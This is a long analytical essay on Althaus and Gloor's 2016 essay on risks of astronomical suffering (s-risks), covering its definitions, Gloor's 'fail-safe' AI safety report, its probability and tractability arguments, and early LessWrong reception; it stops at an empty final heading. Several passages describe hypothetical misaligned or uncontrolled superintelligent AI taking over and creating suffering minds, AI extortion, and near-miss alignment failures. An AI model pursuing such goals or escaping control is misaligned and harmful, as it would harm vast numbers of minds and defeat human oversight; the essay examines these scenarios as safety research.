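# Althaus and Gloor's 2016 essay "Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering: A Neglected Priority"

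## What an s-risk is and where the idea came from

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an event that would cause a cosmically significant amount of suffering. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave the idea its best-known statement in September 2016, in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, an essay for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small research group that later renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). They complained that people who want to shape the far future mostly ask whether humanity will survive, and much less often ask how much suffering a surviving civilisation, or whatever replaces it, would produce.

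The essay's likely readers were in effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out where their money and working hours do the most good. Some of them care most about the far future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. By 2016 this group had a settled vocabulary, mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Althaus and Gloor began by objecting to its central term.

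### Existential risk, and how it shrank to extinction

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". To reach this definition, he classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal one kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks are global and terminal.

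The second half of the definition matters here because a civilisation can lose its potential without dying. Of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops much further. In a "shriek", it does develop, but only into a very narrow slice of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly loses the things we value. In one of his shrieks, a single uploaded mind (a human mind copied into a computer) takes over the world and remakes it to its own taste. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that in the worst case such a world would be "worse than worthless", but he did little with the idea.

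Many readers nevertheless took "existential risk" to mean extinction risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, observed that most discussion had dealt with extinction alone. Althaus and Gloor give two examples: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which in September 2016 described its subject as "human extinction-level risks", and a magazine article by Ross Andersen that switched from one term to the other within two sentences. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, gives the wider definition but still treats the two terms as interchangeable for its own purposes. This is probably partly for convenience, because extinction is easy to define, whereas calling a surviving civilisation "flawed" requires a value judgment.

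The narrow reading leaves out every future that is worse than extinction. The broad reading includes such futures but makes them easy to overlook, because it groups them with futures that are merely empty. For example, Bostrom's 2013 paper recommends "maxipok", a rule of thumb that says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A lifeless galaxy fails that test, and a galaxy full of tortured minds presumably does too, but the rule gives no reason to prefer the first to the second. Bostrom also measured the loss in a catastrophe by the value that would otherwise have existed, at least 10^16 human lives on Earth alone, and by that measure the obvious worst case is a future with zero value. He knew that outcomes could be worse than that. A note to the 2013 paper mentions a possible further grade of severity, "hellish", for states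 much worse than death, but sets it aside. He also allowed that one existential catastrophe can be worse than another, and he offered maxipok only as a rough guide.

A later FRI paper, Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), tried to explain the hellish grade by analogy with individual lives. Most people think some fates are worse than death. In a survey the paper cites, a majority of severely ill hospital patients rated incontinence and dependence on a feeding tube that way, though they were imagining these conditions and had not necessarily lived with them. Some people also choose euthanasia where it is legal. If a person can be worse off than dead, a civilisation might be worse off than extinct. If we crudely score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and nobody at all as 0, a future is worse than extinction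 once the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones. The analogy shows that such futures make sense as a category, but gives no evidence about how likely they are.

### Tomasik, FRI and suffering-focused ethics

The people who took up this category mostly held some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give primary or special weight to preventing suffering. Some think it matters more to make existing people happy than to create new happy people, so they see real harm in creating a miserable life but no loss in not creating a happy one. Others think that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture. Still others think that happiness is just the absence of suffering, a view Sotala and Gloor trace to Buddhism and Epicureanism. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, can reach similar conclusions. None of these views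 requires indifference to everything else, but they give less weight to the enormous number of happy future lives in Bostrom's calculations and a lot of weight to an enormous number of miserable ones.

Brian Tomasik had been writing from this standpoint for a decade. He first put his essays on utilitarianism online in 2006 and renamed the collection "Essays on Reducing Suffering" two years later. In 2011 he posted "A few dystopic future scenarios" on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, where he already discussed simulations whose inhabitants suffer. He treated the subject more fully in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, which Althaus and Gloor cite as a work of 2013. There he argued that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering. He still recommended against trying to stop it, because many people care deeply about humanity's spread into space, and suggested working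 to make an intergalactic future a good one if it comes. The 2016 essay also combines a gloomy forecast with a cooperative policy.

FRI grew out of this work. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik ran a Facebook poll in July 2013 to name a new institute on future suffering, and the institute dates from that month. He left Microsoft in October to do research.

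People worried about bad futures short of extinction before this work. A commenter on a 2017 explainer recalled that in the late 1990s the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, talked about futures nobody would want to live in. As the commenter remembered it, much of that talk was about values drifting away from ours, and only some of it was about suffering.

### Gloor's "fail-safe" report

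The essay's most direct forerunner was *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), an FRI report dated June, three months before the essay. In it, Gloor applied Tomasik's concern to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or humanity intend. He credited Tomasik with the report's central idea.

Gloor began with how much has to go right for a superintelligent AI to produce something like utopia. The right people must build it first, work out a satisfying account of which values it should have, and find a way to give it those values. They may also have to solve some deep problems about how an ideal agent makes decisions, and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. Most discussion treated anything less than full success as failure. Gloor pointed out that failures could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, and that avoiding a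 few terrible kinds of outcome might be easier than achieving a narrowly defined good one. Since other people were already working toward the good outcome, he wanted some to work on avoiding the terrible ones. He called this the "fail-safe" approach because it aims to ensure that, if control of the AI fails, the AI at least causes less suffering than it would have without the precaution.

He sorted the bad outcomes by how control fails:

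- The makers get exactly the AI they wanted, and what they wanted is cruel or careless. They might wish to punish an outgroup, or might not care about minds unlike their own.
- The makers mean well and almost succeed. This is a "near miss". Gloor's example is an AI that fills the universe with humanlike beings under conditions meant to be good for them, where a mistake in the specification makes those conditions miserable.
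- Nobody intended the AI's goals at all. It may still create suffering as a by-product, for instance by running worker programs that can suffer, or by simulating evolution in enough detail that the simulated animals feel pain.

More alignment work might increase suffering if it leads to a near miss, an AI with nearly human goals. Gloor thought such an AI might produce more suffering than one with goals unrelated to ours, because it would deal with large numbers of sentient beings, while the unrelated AI would have little direct interest in them. He therefore wanted researchers to start with the problems that could cause the worst near misses.

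Gloor also argued that, among AIs with unintended goals, one with modest goals could be more dangerous than one with ambitious goals. The suffering in these cases comes from the means the AI uses, such as simulations and colonising machinery, rather than from the goals themselves. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to limit its simulations, because each one uses matter that could have become paperclips. If its only goal is to protect one paperclip, it can use the rest of the galaxy for other things, so it might run far more simulations. Gloor thought systems that pursue only their own reward signal might behave this way, and he took that as a tentative reason to concentrate safety work on reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward.

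The remedies were only sketched. One was a simple backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails a safety check, and another was to test early systems only on goals that would do little harm if a system unexpectedly became very powerful. Gloor acknowledged that FRI had come to such questions late because it had focused on whether AI safety as a whole is good or bad for someone who wants less suffering. He now thought it more useful to ask which parts of the field help. The 2016 essay calls this kind of work "worst-case AI safety" and includes it in a general case for prioritizing s-risks.

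### The name and its two definitions

Accounts differ on who coined the term. In the essay's first footnote, Althaus and Gloor say that Tomasik "essentially coined" it. In a 2017 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, Althaus called the essay the article that introduced the term "s-risk". Both can be true if Tomasik coined the phrase "risks of astronomical suffering" and the essay introduced the abbreviation, which seems the most likely explanation. Bostrom had a different name, "hyper-existential catastrophe", which EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* traces to a talk he gave in July 2014.

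The definition has changed since 2016. In his 2017 *S-risk FAQ*, Tobias Baumann, a researcher close to FRI, quoted the essay as defining s-risks by the quantity of suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Sotala and Gloor used nearly the same words that year. The version of the essay last edited in August 2019 instead has the phrase "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to the expected future suffering that our actions can affect.

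The older definition compares future suffering with the suffering in Earth's past. If humanity settles other galaxies and grows to 10^35 beings, the suffering of even a minute fraction of them would exceed everything that people have suffered so far. Almost any large future would then contain an s-risk, and the term would no longer distinguish one such future from another. The newer definition instead compares an event with the suffering we expect in the future. If we expect the equivalent of 10^30 miserable lives that we could do something about, an event that adds 10^20 more is an s-risk under the older definition but too small to count under the newer one. The newer definition includes only suffering we can affect, because the universe may hold vast suffering beyond anyone's reach, and no event within our reach would look significant next to that total.

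The change risks making s-risks important by definition. If an event counts as an s-risk only when it makes up a notable share of the suffering we could prevent, then anyone who mainly wants to prevent suffering must care about s-risks, provided something can be done about them. This is close to a tautology, and how close depends on whether "significant" already takes in the event's probability, which the wording leaves open. Read literally, the definition compares the suffering an event would cause if it happened with the total we expect, so an event can qualify and still be too improbable to deserve attention. If "significant" does take in probability, the definition itself makes s-risks a priority for such a person. Either way, the definition cannot show that any real prospect meets it.

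Both definitions are now in use. Baumann's current FAQ opens with the new one and still has the old one further down, and LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* keeps the old one. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, quotes the new one with the date 2016. That date is misleading because the text now online was edited after September 2016. It uses the name CLR and links to the 2017 paper by Sotala and Gloor. No archived copy of the original has turned up, so any account of the essay has to rely on the edited version. Apart from the definition, the only change for which the earlier wording survives is in the summary. An abstract preserved in an online bibliography, under Althaus and Gloor (2019), *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, has "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the essay now has "cosmically significant amounts".

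### An s-risk that is not an existential risk

To distinguish s-risks from existential risks, Althaus and Gloor imagine a future that already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The number added is more than a million billion times the present human population and, on an estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite, about as many minds as a single star could support. Yet there are still ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one. The event is an s-risk but not an existential risk, because intelligent life hasn't died out and nothing has drastically curtailed its potential. A footnote in the essay concedes that the future would have been better still had the 10^25 been happy too, but if each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy one as −1, the improvement is about two parts in ten billion.

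Both parts of that verdict depend on further assumptions. The example fits the old definition better than the new one. If we already expected 10^30 unhappy beings in so large a future, another 10^25 would add only 0.001%, which is hard to call significant. The claim that the event is not an existential risk depends on values. The future as a whole stays good unless one unhappy life outweighs ten billion happy ones, which someone who thinks nothing can make up for torture may well believe.

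Baumann sets out the possible combinations with a case for each:

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| **Not an existential risk** | Programs that suffer while doing useful work for a thriving civilisation | Utopia |

He adds that the lower left cell would be empty if "potential" meant the potential for a future without severe suffering, since every s-risk would then destroy it. LessWrong's entry adopts this reading and counts s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's wording. Philosophers haven't settled what the wording covers. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. In practice, the definition may matter less than the conflict between reducing the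 two risks. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats astronomical suffering and extinction as separate dangers partly because measures that reduce one may increase the other.

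## The argument of September 2016

Althaus and Gloor argue that astronomical suffering is more likely than most people who think about the far future believe, that preventing it may be feasible, and that almost nobody is trying. They conclude that reducing s-risks is a plausible priority for many value systems, including ones that care a great deal about happiness. The essay is only a few pages long, and much of the important reasoning is in its footnotes.

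### How likely is astronomical suffering?

Althaus and Gloor concede that if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count about equally, they expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly a lot more. They reject the ratio of 1,000,000 to 1 that some prominent effective altruists had given them in private. They also doubt that the median future is as good as the average, because a few unlikely scenarios supply most of the expected happiness. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a future with 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering, and a 90% chance of one with 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering. Expected happiness then exceeds expected suffering by about 56 to 1, but there is a 90% chance that the future contains more suffering than happiness.

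Part of their case against the million is psychological. People overestimate the chance of good events (optimism bias), and they tend to believe what they would like to be true. Thinking about vast suffering is depressing, while working toward utopia is inspiring. Preventing extinction also appeals to self-interest, since it protects our own lives and families. All of this may be true, but it only explains how the optimists could have gone wrong, without showing that they did. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, points out that there is also a pessimism bias and that the net direction is unclear. The points about depression and self-interest are mostly about motivation, and help explain why few people work on s-risks, but a person can find a subject depressing and still estimate its probability correctly.

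Althaus and Gloor cite factory farming, where technology's effect has been negative, against the usual case for optimism, which is that nearly everyone prefers happiness to suffering and that technology has made life better. The number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, according to DiGiovanni. Gloor observed in *Our Mission*, a former FRI web page, that this happened even though attitudes to animals are much better than in medieval times. A reasonable reply, which Sotala and Gloor credit to West, is that people are "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells becomes cheaper than raising animals, the same laziness will lead people to stop farming animals. So decent values alone don't prevent suffering on a huge scale when the suffering is useful to someone. Whether it would still be useful to an advanced civilisation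 is a separate question.

### Overlooked sources of suffering

Althaus and Gloor think people miss several such uses. Two of them, worker programs that can suffer and simulations with sentient inhabitants, come from Gloor's report of June 2016. They write that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds "for even the slightest benefit" to its goals. By the same reasoning, it would get rid of them to save even a small amount of resources. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether minds that suffer are ever the most efficient way to do a job.

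The evidence on this is thin. Sotala and Gloor note that evolution arrived at pain, so pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. They also cite the psychologist Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses (fear makes us flee), while positive ones lead us to play, explore and build skills and friendships. The specific responses might be useful to an AI that wanted to keep control of its worker programs, and the rest unnecessary. The workers would then have bad experiences and few good ones. But if suffering requires something special, such as a particular kind of self-model, most worker programs might not suffer at all.

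In extortion, by contrast, someone creates suffering precisely because others hate it. An indifferent faction in conflict with a compassionate one can threaten to make minds suffer unless it gets its way. This argument doesn't assume anything about what makes a good worker. A successful threat never has to be carried out, so the danger comes from threats that fail. DiGiovanni acknowledges that rational AIs would have a reason to avoid such outcomes because they leave everyone worse off, but points out that rational human parties still go to war.

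### Many pathways

Althaus and Gloor admit that each of these scenarios is speculative, but reply that their prediction is disjunctive, meaning it comes true if any one of the scenarios happens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten independent pathways to astronomical suffering, each with a 2% chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. People are bad at estimating such probabilities, and the essay cites work by the psychologists Bar-Hillel and Neter on the "disjunction fallacy", in which people rate "A or B" as less likely than A alone, though it can't be.

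The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on the pathways being independent. If all ten require computer programs to be capable of suffering, with a 10% chance that programs can suffer and a 20% chance for each pathway if they can, each pathway still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to about 9%. The 2% is also easy to overestimate, because each pathway is a chain of steps, and five steps with a 50% chance each give only about 3%. Baumann warns against treating plausible assumptions as nearly certain instead of adding up the uncertainty, a mistake that people who write down scenarios are especially likely to make. The sum also doesn't account for scale, since one pathway might produce a billion times as much suffering as another.

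Althaus and Gloor concede in a footnote that good outcomes can also arise in many ways. There could be happy subroutines as well as miserable ones, and happy "Boltzmann brains", minds that form briefly when matter happens to fall into the right arrangement. Althaus and Gloor reply that anyone who gives at least somewhat more weight to suffering will probably still find that the risks outweigh the benefits. They also argue that human values are complex and fragile, so fewer arrangements of matter contain something we would value highly than contain strong suffering, and accidents will more often produce the suffering. For example, many people wouldn't much care whether a Boltzmann brain enjoyed a few seconds of bliss unconnected to any life, but they would care if it were in agony.

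The first reply conflicts with the essay's own assumption, since according to another footnote the discussion of likelihood counts extreme happiness and extreme suffering about equally. The second is more interesting, but the asymmetry mostly disappears for anyone who thinks pleasure is good wherever it occurs, because they will care about the blissful Boltzmann brain. The second reply also applies only to accidents, and Carl Shulman had already argued in 2012 that happiness produced on purpose could outweigh them all.

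Sotala and Gloor later made a related argument from the "Anna Karenina principle" that many things have to go right for a good result, and a single failure is enough to spoil it. They combined it with psychological findings that bad events affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. They also cited some contrary evidence, a study in which slum-dwellers in Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, though people who are satisfied with their lives can still suffer. The principle shows that flourishing is hard to achieve, but a failed attempt at utopia could just as well produce an empty universe as a miserable one.

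### Model uncertainty

The essay's best argument against the million is that nobody understands the far future well enough to be so confident. Suppose we are 99% sure of a model on which the future contains 1,000,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and give 1% to a model on which a future of the same size is split evenly. Expected suffering then comes almost entirely from the second model, and the overall ratio drops to about 200 to 1. One percent of doubt has reduced it by a factor of 5,000. (These numbers are invented too.)

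This depends on the unhappy alternative being about as large as the happy one. If it contains only a thousandth as much experience, the ratio is still about 165,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor also assume that we should move back toward an even split as our confidence falls. That is not obvious, since the people and machines that shape the future will have goals, and few will want suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni lists this and the lack of direct evidence for s-risks among the general reasons to think s-risks very improbable.

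Althaus and Gloor conclude that the probability is "significant" but don't give a number. Sotala and Gloor went further in 2017 and put it in the same range as the probability of extinction, whereas DiGiovanni wrote in 2023 that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. The 2016 arguments give good reason to reject a ratio of a million to one, but little reason to prefer any particular lower ratio.

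### Lottery tickets and exchange rates

The ratio matters for work on extinction risk, which Althaus and Gloor compare to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures. A tiny share of the tickets win something that nearly everyone would call utopia. Others win vast happiness with some serious suffering mixed in, like Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The bad tickets bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Work that only makes survival more likely buys more tickets without changing the proportion of good and bad ones.

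Whether the tickets are worth having depends on the buyer's exchange rate, which is how much happiness they think outweighs a given amount of suffering. DiGiovanni gives the example of two people. One would accept an extra case of kidney stones in the world in return for a thousand extra experiences of falling in love, and the other would not, so the second has the higher exchange rate. By Althaus and Gloor's test, reducing extinction risk is good by a person's values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds that person's exchange rate.

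Suppose the future is expected to hold 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 needs only 10 units of happiness to make up for each unit of suffering, so they should consider survival well worth having. Someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 would need ten times as much happiness as expected, and should regard survival as a loss on average, though the two may agree on every fact about the future. At a ratio of a million to one, both would favor survival. The dispute over the million-to-one figure therefore matters so much to people who care a lot, but not exclusively, about suffering.

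Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, named the two quantities the N-ratio (normative) and the E-ratio (expected), and looked at how surveys could measure people's exchange rates. Baumann notes that people who think nothing can make up for torture have no such rate. For them, the forecast ratio is irrelevant if the future contains any torture.

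The comparison also treats extinction as not buying a ticket. This seems right for an asteroid that kills everyone, but an AI that killed everyone might colonise space, and its future could contain suffering too. Preventing that kind of extinction swaps one ticket for another, so we would have to compare the two futures. Althaus and Gloor say at the start that futures in which humans die out could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain, but the test doesn't account for this.

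Even where the test works, it only shows whether reducing extinction risk is good, not whether it is the best thing to do. Baumann similarly says that what matters is how much suffering we could prevent, or happiness we could create, with additional resources, rather than how much of each the future holds. For the person with an exchange rate of 10, the future is worth 10 − 1 = 9, measured in units of suffering. If survival is already close to certain, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth 0.09, while removing one percent of the expected suffering is worth about 0.01. By this measure, s-risk work would have to be nine times as effective to be the better choice. Althaus and Gloor accept that this concern is valid, but answer that the difference in tractability and neglectedness may be large enough to reverse the comparison.

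### Is it easier to avoid the worst?

Tractability and neglectedness come from a rule of thumb in effective altruism. Oesterheld (2017) explains in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that people try to approximate the expected value of working on a problem by rating its scale, how solvable it is and how few resources already go to it.

On tractability, Althaus and Gloor repeat the June report's claim that the worst outcomes may be easier to avoid than the best are to achieve. They compare creating vast happiness without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye in the space of possible outcomes. The claim is plausible, since it is easier to miss one bad patch on a dartboard than to hit the centre. But if the bad patch is small, we would probably have missed it anyway, and trying to avoid it gains us little. Tractability depends on how far we can lower the probability of the worst outcomes,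 not on how likely we are to avoid them.

The claim that the work is tractable also conflicts with the argument from many pathways. If there are ten independent pathways with a 2% chance each, blocking one of them only reduces the total risk from about 18% to about 17%. The more independent pathways there are, the less any one precaution achieves. For the work to be tractable, a few causes have to account for most of the danger, or many pathways have to share a weak point. DiGiovanni states as an explicit premise that a relatively small set of factors accounts for much of the expected suffering and that people alive now can influence them. AI is the obvious candidate, because one system with locked-in goals could determine what happens along many of the pathways. That helps the case for tractability, but it also means the pathways aren't independent, so the 18% was too high (assuming the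 2% was right).

Althaus and Gloor name only one kind of intervention here, worst-case AI safety. The specific proposals are in the June report, where Gloor acknowledged how little anyone had worked out. His backup goal would need safety criteria that people with different values can accept, and it would have to take over only in the right circumstances. His harmless test goals would have to be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress with. Gloor expected developers who take no safety precautions to be the hardest to persuade to use any of these proposals.

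A year later, Sotala and Gloor found a further problem with the seemingly natural backup goal of "reduce suffering". In a world with several superintelligent AIs, it would give the others a reason to create suffering in order to coerce the AI that had this goal. They still thought it much easier to give an AI goals that avoid terrible outcomes than to give it all of human values. DiGiovanni makes the same comparison and calls the overall answer "unclear". Reducing s-risks might require only rough control over an AI's preferences, while alignment requires great precision, but the problems also have to be hard or obscure enough that other people wouldn't solve them anyway.

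### What neglect shows

The claim of neglect is easier to check. Althaus and Gloor write that FRI was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks. They credit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with significant effort on the problem, and they thank Shulman and Bostrom in particular. But they say that s-risks received only a very small portion of all the effort to shape the long-term future.

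They infer from this that there should be several "low-hanging fruits", easy opportunities that nobody has taken yet. Neglect is weak evidence for this. It makes easy opportunities more likely if there were any to begin with, but a problem can also be neglected because people examined it and found nothing useful to do. The psychological points are more helpful here than they were on likelihood, because if people avoid the subject because it is depressing, their avoidance tells us little about whether the work is possible. But the essay offers almost no examples of these opportunities. It recommends research into effective strategies, which is sensible for a young field but suggests that in 2016 the easy opportunities were mostly a prediction.

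Being early may also have disadvantages. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) describes realising that starting on a new cause takes set-up work, after first thinking it an advantage that almost nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. The same presumably applies to s-risks, where the first researchers had to work out what the problem was before they could look for solutions.

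Counting organisations can also overstate the neglect. For example, DiGiovanni says that reducing political polarisation might reduce s-risks, and many people already work on that for other reasons. Baumann adds that we should count the efforts of future people, who may deal with much of the problem themselves. He distinguishes outcomes that are bad for everyone, which others will have a motive to prevent, from outcomes that only the minority who care about animals or artificial minds consider bad. The argument that s-risks are neglected is stronger for the second kind, which includes the suffering subroutines.

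### Extinction risk, AI safety and cooperation

Althaus and Gloor argue that work to prevent extinction often fails to make the future better in any robust way, and they recommend that people with suffering-focused values address s-risks first. They don't tell readers to stop working on extinction, and in a footnote they distinguish between several kinds of this work. Greater global stability plausibly improves both our chances of survival and the quality of what follows. Some AI safety work may reduce both the chance of extinction and the chance that a misaligned AI causes a lot of suffering. Disaster shelters could help humanity survive a catastrophe, but the survivors might rebuild with worse values and more dangerous arms races than we have now.

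In 2016, Althaus and Gloor saw AI alignment as partly helpful for reducing risks of astronomical suffering. They wanted worst-case AI safety to come first, or at least early, because they thought it unlikely that we would get everything right, but they did not argue that ordinary alignment work was harmful. The essay mentions near misses only in a passing reference to "suboptimally aligned" AI, although Gloor had discussed them three months earlier.

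Althaus and Gloor also ask s-risk reducers to cooperate with people who want humanity to survive and spread through space, partly because of moral uncertainty. They suggest a "moral parliament", in which each moral view gets votes according to how plausible we find it. Suffering reduction would get many votes, so even someone who doesn't hold a suffering-focused view should put significant resources into it. Likewise, a person who mainly cares about suffering might be wrong, and should welcome some effort to keep humanity's options open so that later generations can think the matter through. DiGiovanni objects that this doesn't favour preventing extinction in particular, because futures with s-risks also tend to be ones in which people with human values have lost control and can't use those options.

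The other reason is mutual gain, an idea Althaus and Gloor share with Tomasik. DiGiovanni later gave an example. If one group lobbies governments against space exploration and another lobbies for it, much of their effort cancels out, and both would do better to agree on a policy that takes less of their resources. Althaus and Gloor hoped that the optimists and pessimists could together outweigh everyone who doesn't care about the far future at all. But they describe no actual bargain, and a compromise is worth making for the pessimists only if the optimists do something about suffering in return.

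Sotala and Gloor proposed looking first for work that reduces both risks, or reduces one without increasing the other. Work on global stability probably qualifies, as does some work on AI safety. Disaster shelters may not, and someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 might prefer that nobody built them. Althaus and Gloor would ask that person not to interfere with the builders and to work instead on what could go wrong afterwards.

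## How early readers responded, 2016 and 2017

Althaus and Gloor's essay attracted very little public comment when it came out. A link posted to LessWrong on 14 October 2016 received four comments, which discussed whether suffering is simpler or more common than happiness. None addressed the essay's main claim that reducing s-risks should be a priority.

The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, seems to have even less from those months. Its *S-risk* page lists no posts from late 2016, but the page omits even the forum's own copy of the essay, so it may have missed an early post. That copy has 46 points and one comment, which warns that dictators will use life extension to torture their opponents for centuries. The comment refers to an article from 2018, so it can't be an early response. The copy uses the name CLR, but Vollmer still describes a change of name as upcoming in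 *Effective Altruism Foundation*, a post about the foundation's plans for 2020. So either the copy was posted in 2020 or later, or someone updated its text.

According to Timelines, Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder in effective altruism, talked with Tomasik on 6 October about which beings are conscious. This was the only related event that autumn. The question bears on which future minds could suffer, but the conversation was part of a separate investigation and not a response to the essay.

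### Daniel's talk in Boston

Nine months after the essay, Max Daniel, FRI's executive director, presented the idea at EA Global in Boston, a conference for effective altruists. The written version of his talk, *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), opens with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A man named Matt has to get Greta, an uploaded human mind, to run her owner's smart home. She refuses, so he speeds up time for her, and she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt does this to make her obey, not out of sadism. Daniel asked his audience to imagine the same thing happening to a vast population of such minds.

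He then took Bostrom's grid of scope and severity, extended it to fates worse than death, and put s-risks in the far corner. This made them the worst kind of existential risk, whereas Althaus and Gloor had wanted to keep the two apart. (A passage that FRI updated in 2019 allows that some s-risks may not be existential risks.)

The case for priority was much like the essay's, but with a bolder claim about probability. Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they require only superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can feel, both of which people worried about AI already took seriously. They also don't require evil intent. For example, the first artificial minds might be able to suffer but not to use language, and we might hurt them in large numbers without noticing. Daniel put the burden of proof on anyone who worried about AI extinction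 but not about s-risks. This seems too quick, because an AI that takes over may kill everyone whether or not it then builds minds that suffer, so an s-risk from such an AI requires a further step. Some s-risks require no takeover, which raises their probability relative to extinction, but Daniel didn't try to estimate the net effect.

He gave a toy example to illustrate tractability. If we could make sure that a superintelligent AI shuts down after 1,000 years, we would do little to prevent extinction, but we would prevent any s-risk that takes longer than that. He also raised the worry, which the essay doesn't discuss, that the subject is too strange to win support. He answered that ten years earlier most people had ridiculed worries about superintelligent AI too.

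Sotala shared the talk on LessWrong, where it received 106 comments. One regular, cousin_it, called it the most important thing he had read there in a long time. He reasoned that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, so perhaps everyone should work on s-risks, and he asked for counterarguments. He had considered probability but not tractability or neglectedness. Daniel had warned in the talk against inferring that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, because all three factors also matter.

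The difference between four comments and 106 is weak evidence of what effective altruists in general thought. The same talk got one comment on the EA Forum. About a dozen people wrote most of the LessWrong thread, including several connected with FRI, and parts of it are about *Star Trek* and the merits of factory farming. People who find an idea dull or upsetting mostly don't comment on it. LessWrong readers and effective altruists were also overlapping but distinct groups, and influential people often gave their views in private, as the effective altruists with the million-to-one estimate had done. The threads are good evidence of what objections informed readers could raise, but poor evidence of how many people agreed with them. There was at least some wider interest by October 2017, when the EA Newsletter linked to Gloor's case that AI is a priority for reducing suffering.

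### Had everyone known already?

Another LessWrong regular, komponisto, found the excitement strange because he thought s-risks had been conventional wisdom on the site all along. He mentioned a notorious old controversy there about one class of such risks. He also thought MIRI's research on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, covered s-risks implicitly. Alex Mennen replied that decision theory deals with abstract preferences. It can describe an agent who prefers A to B and B to C, but the mathematics is the same whether C is death or torture, as long as the ratio of the differences in utility is the same.

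Sotala remembered the conventional wisdom differently. He recalled people thinking that an AI gone wrong would most likely kill everyone, and that the next most likely result was a future that went against our values even if it made us very happy. After the old controversy, some people wanted never to mention the subject again and others kept complaining about how the site had handled it, but he had never seen anyone conclude that s-risks deserved dedicated work.

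cousin_it told komponisto that he had assumed s-risks were much less likely than extinction, which he still believed, and had wrongly concluded that he needn't worry about them. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor, linked to discussions going back to 2012 and asked cousin_it whether he hadn't realised all this himself back then. cousin_it answered that in 2012 he hadn't seen that an AI built by humans could do much more harm than a successful one could do good, because pain is easier to produce than what humans value. komponisto, for his part, accepted that it might not have been conventional wisdom that preventing terrible futures needs strategies of its own, and Sotala thought this was one of the main contributions of the talk. So at least some readers knew that such futures were possible and hadn't followed the thought any further. This supports the 2016 essay's claim of neglect, though it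 suggests that people's ignorance of the possible sources of suffering was only part of the reason.

Althaus asked cousin_it why the essay hadn't had the same effect, and whether he had missed it in October or it had "(catastrophically)" failed to explain s-risks. cousin_it said that he had seen similar articles, but that this was the first to shake him. Another reader, casebash, thought that "s-risks" was a catchy name and should have been in the essay's title. He also pointed out that someone could read the summary, introduction and conclusion without learning that its authors might consider s-risks much more important than extinction risks.

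Gloor replied that he was confident of that conclusion only for people who think reducing suffering matters a great deal more than promoting happiness. He and Althaus had therefore written the essay in a "balanced" way, setting out different perspectives and avoiding very strong claims. He still worried that it hadn't got the point across. He added that anyone who believes happiness can be produced as efficiently as suffering should probably still prioritise preventing extinction, because more futures will be optimised for good outcomes than for bad ones. This position is narrower than the essay's conclusion that s-risks are a plausible priority for many value systems. It also means that the essay's caution, which probably reduced its readership, fairly reflected what Gloor believed.

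### Christiano's factor of a thousand

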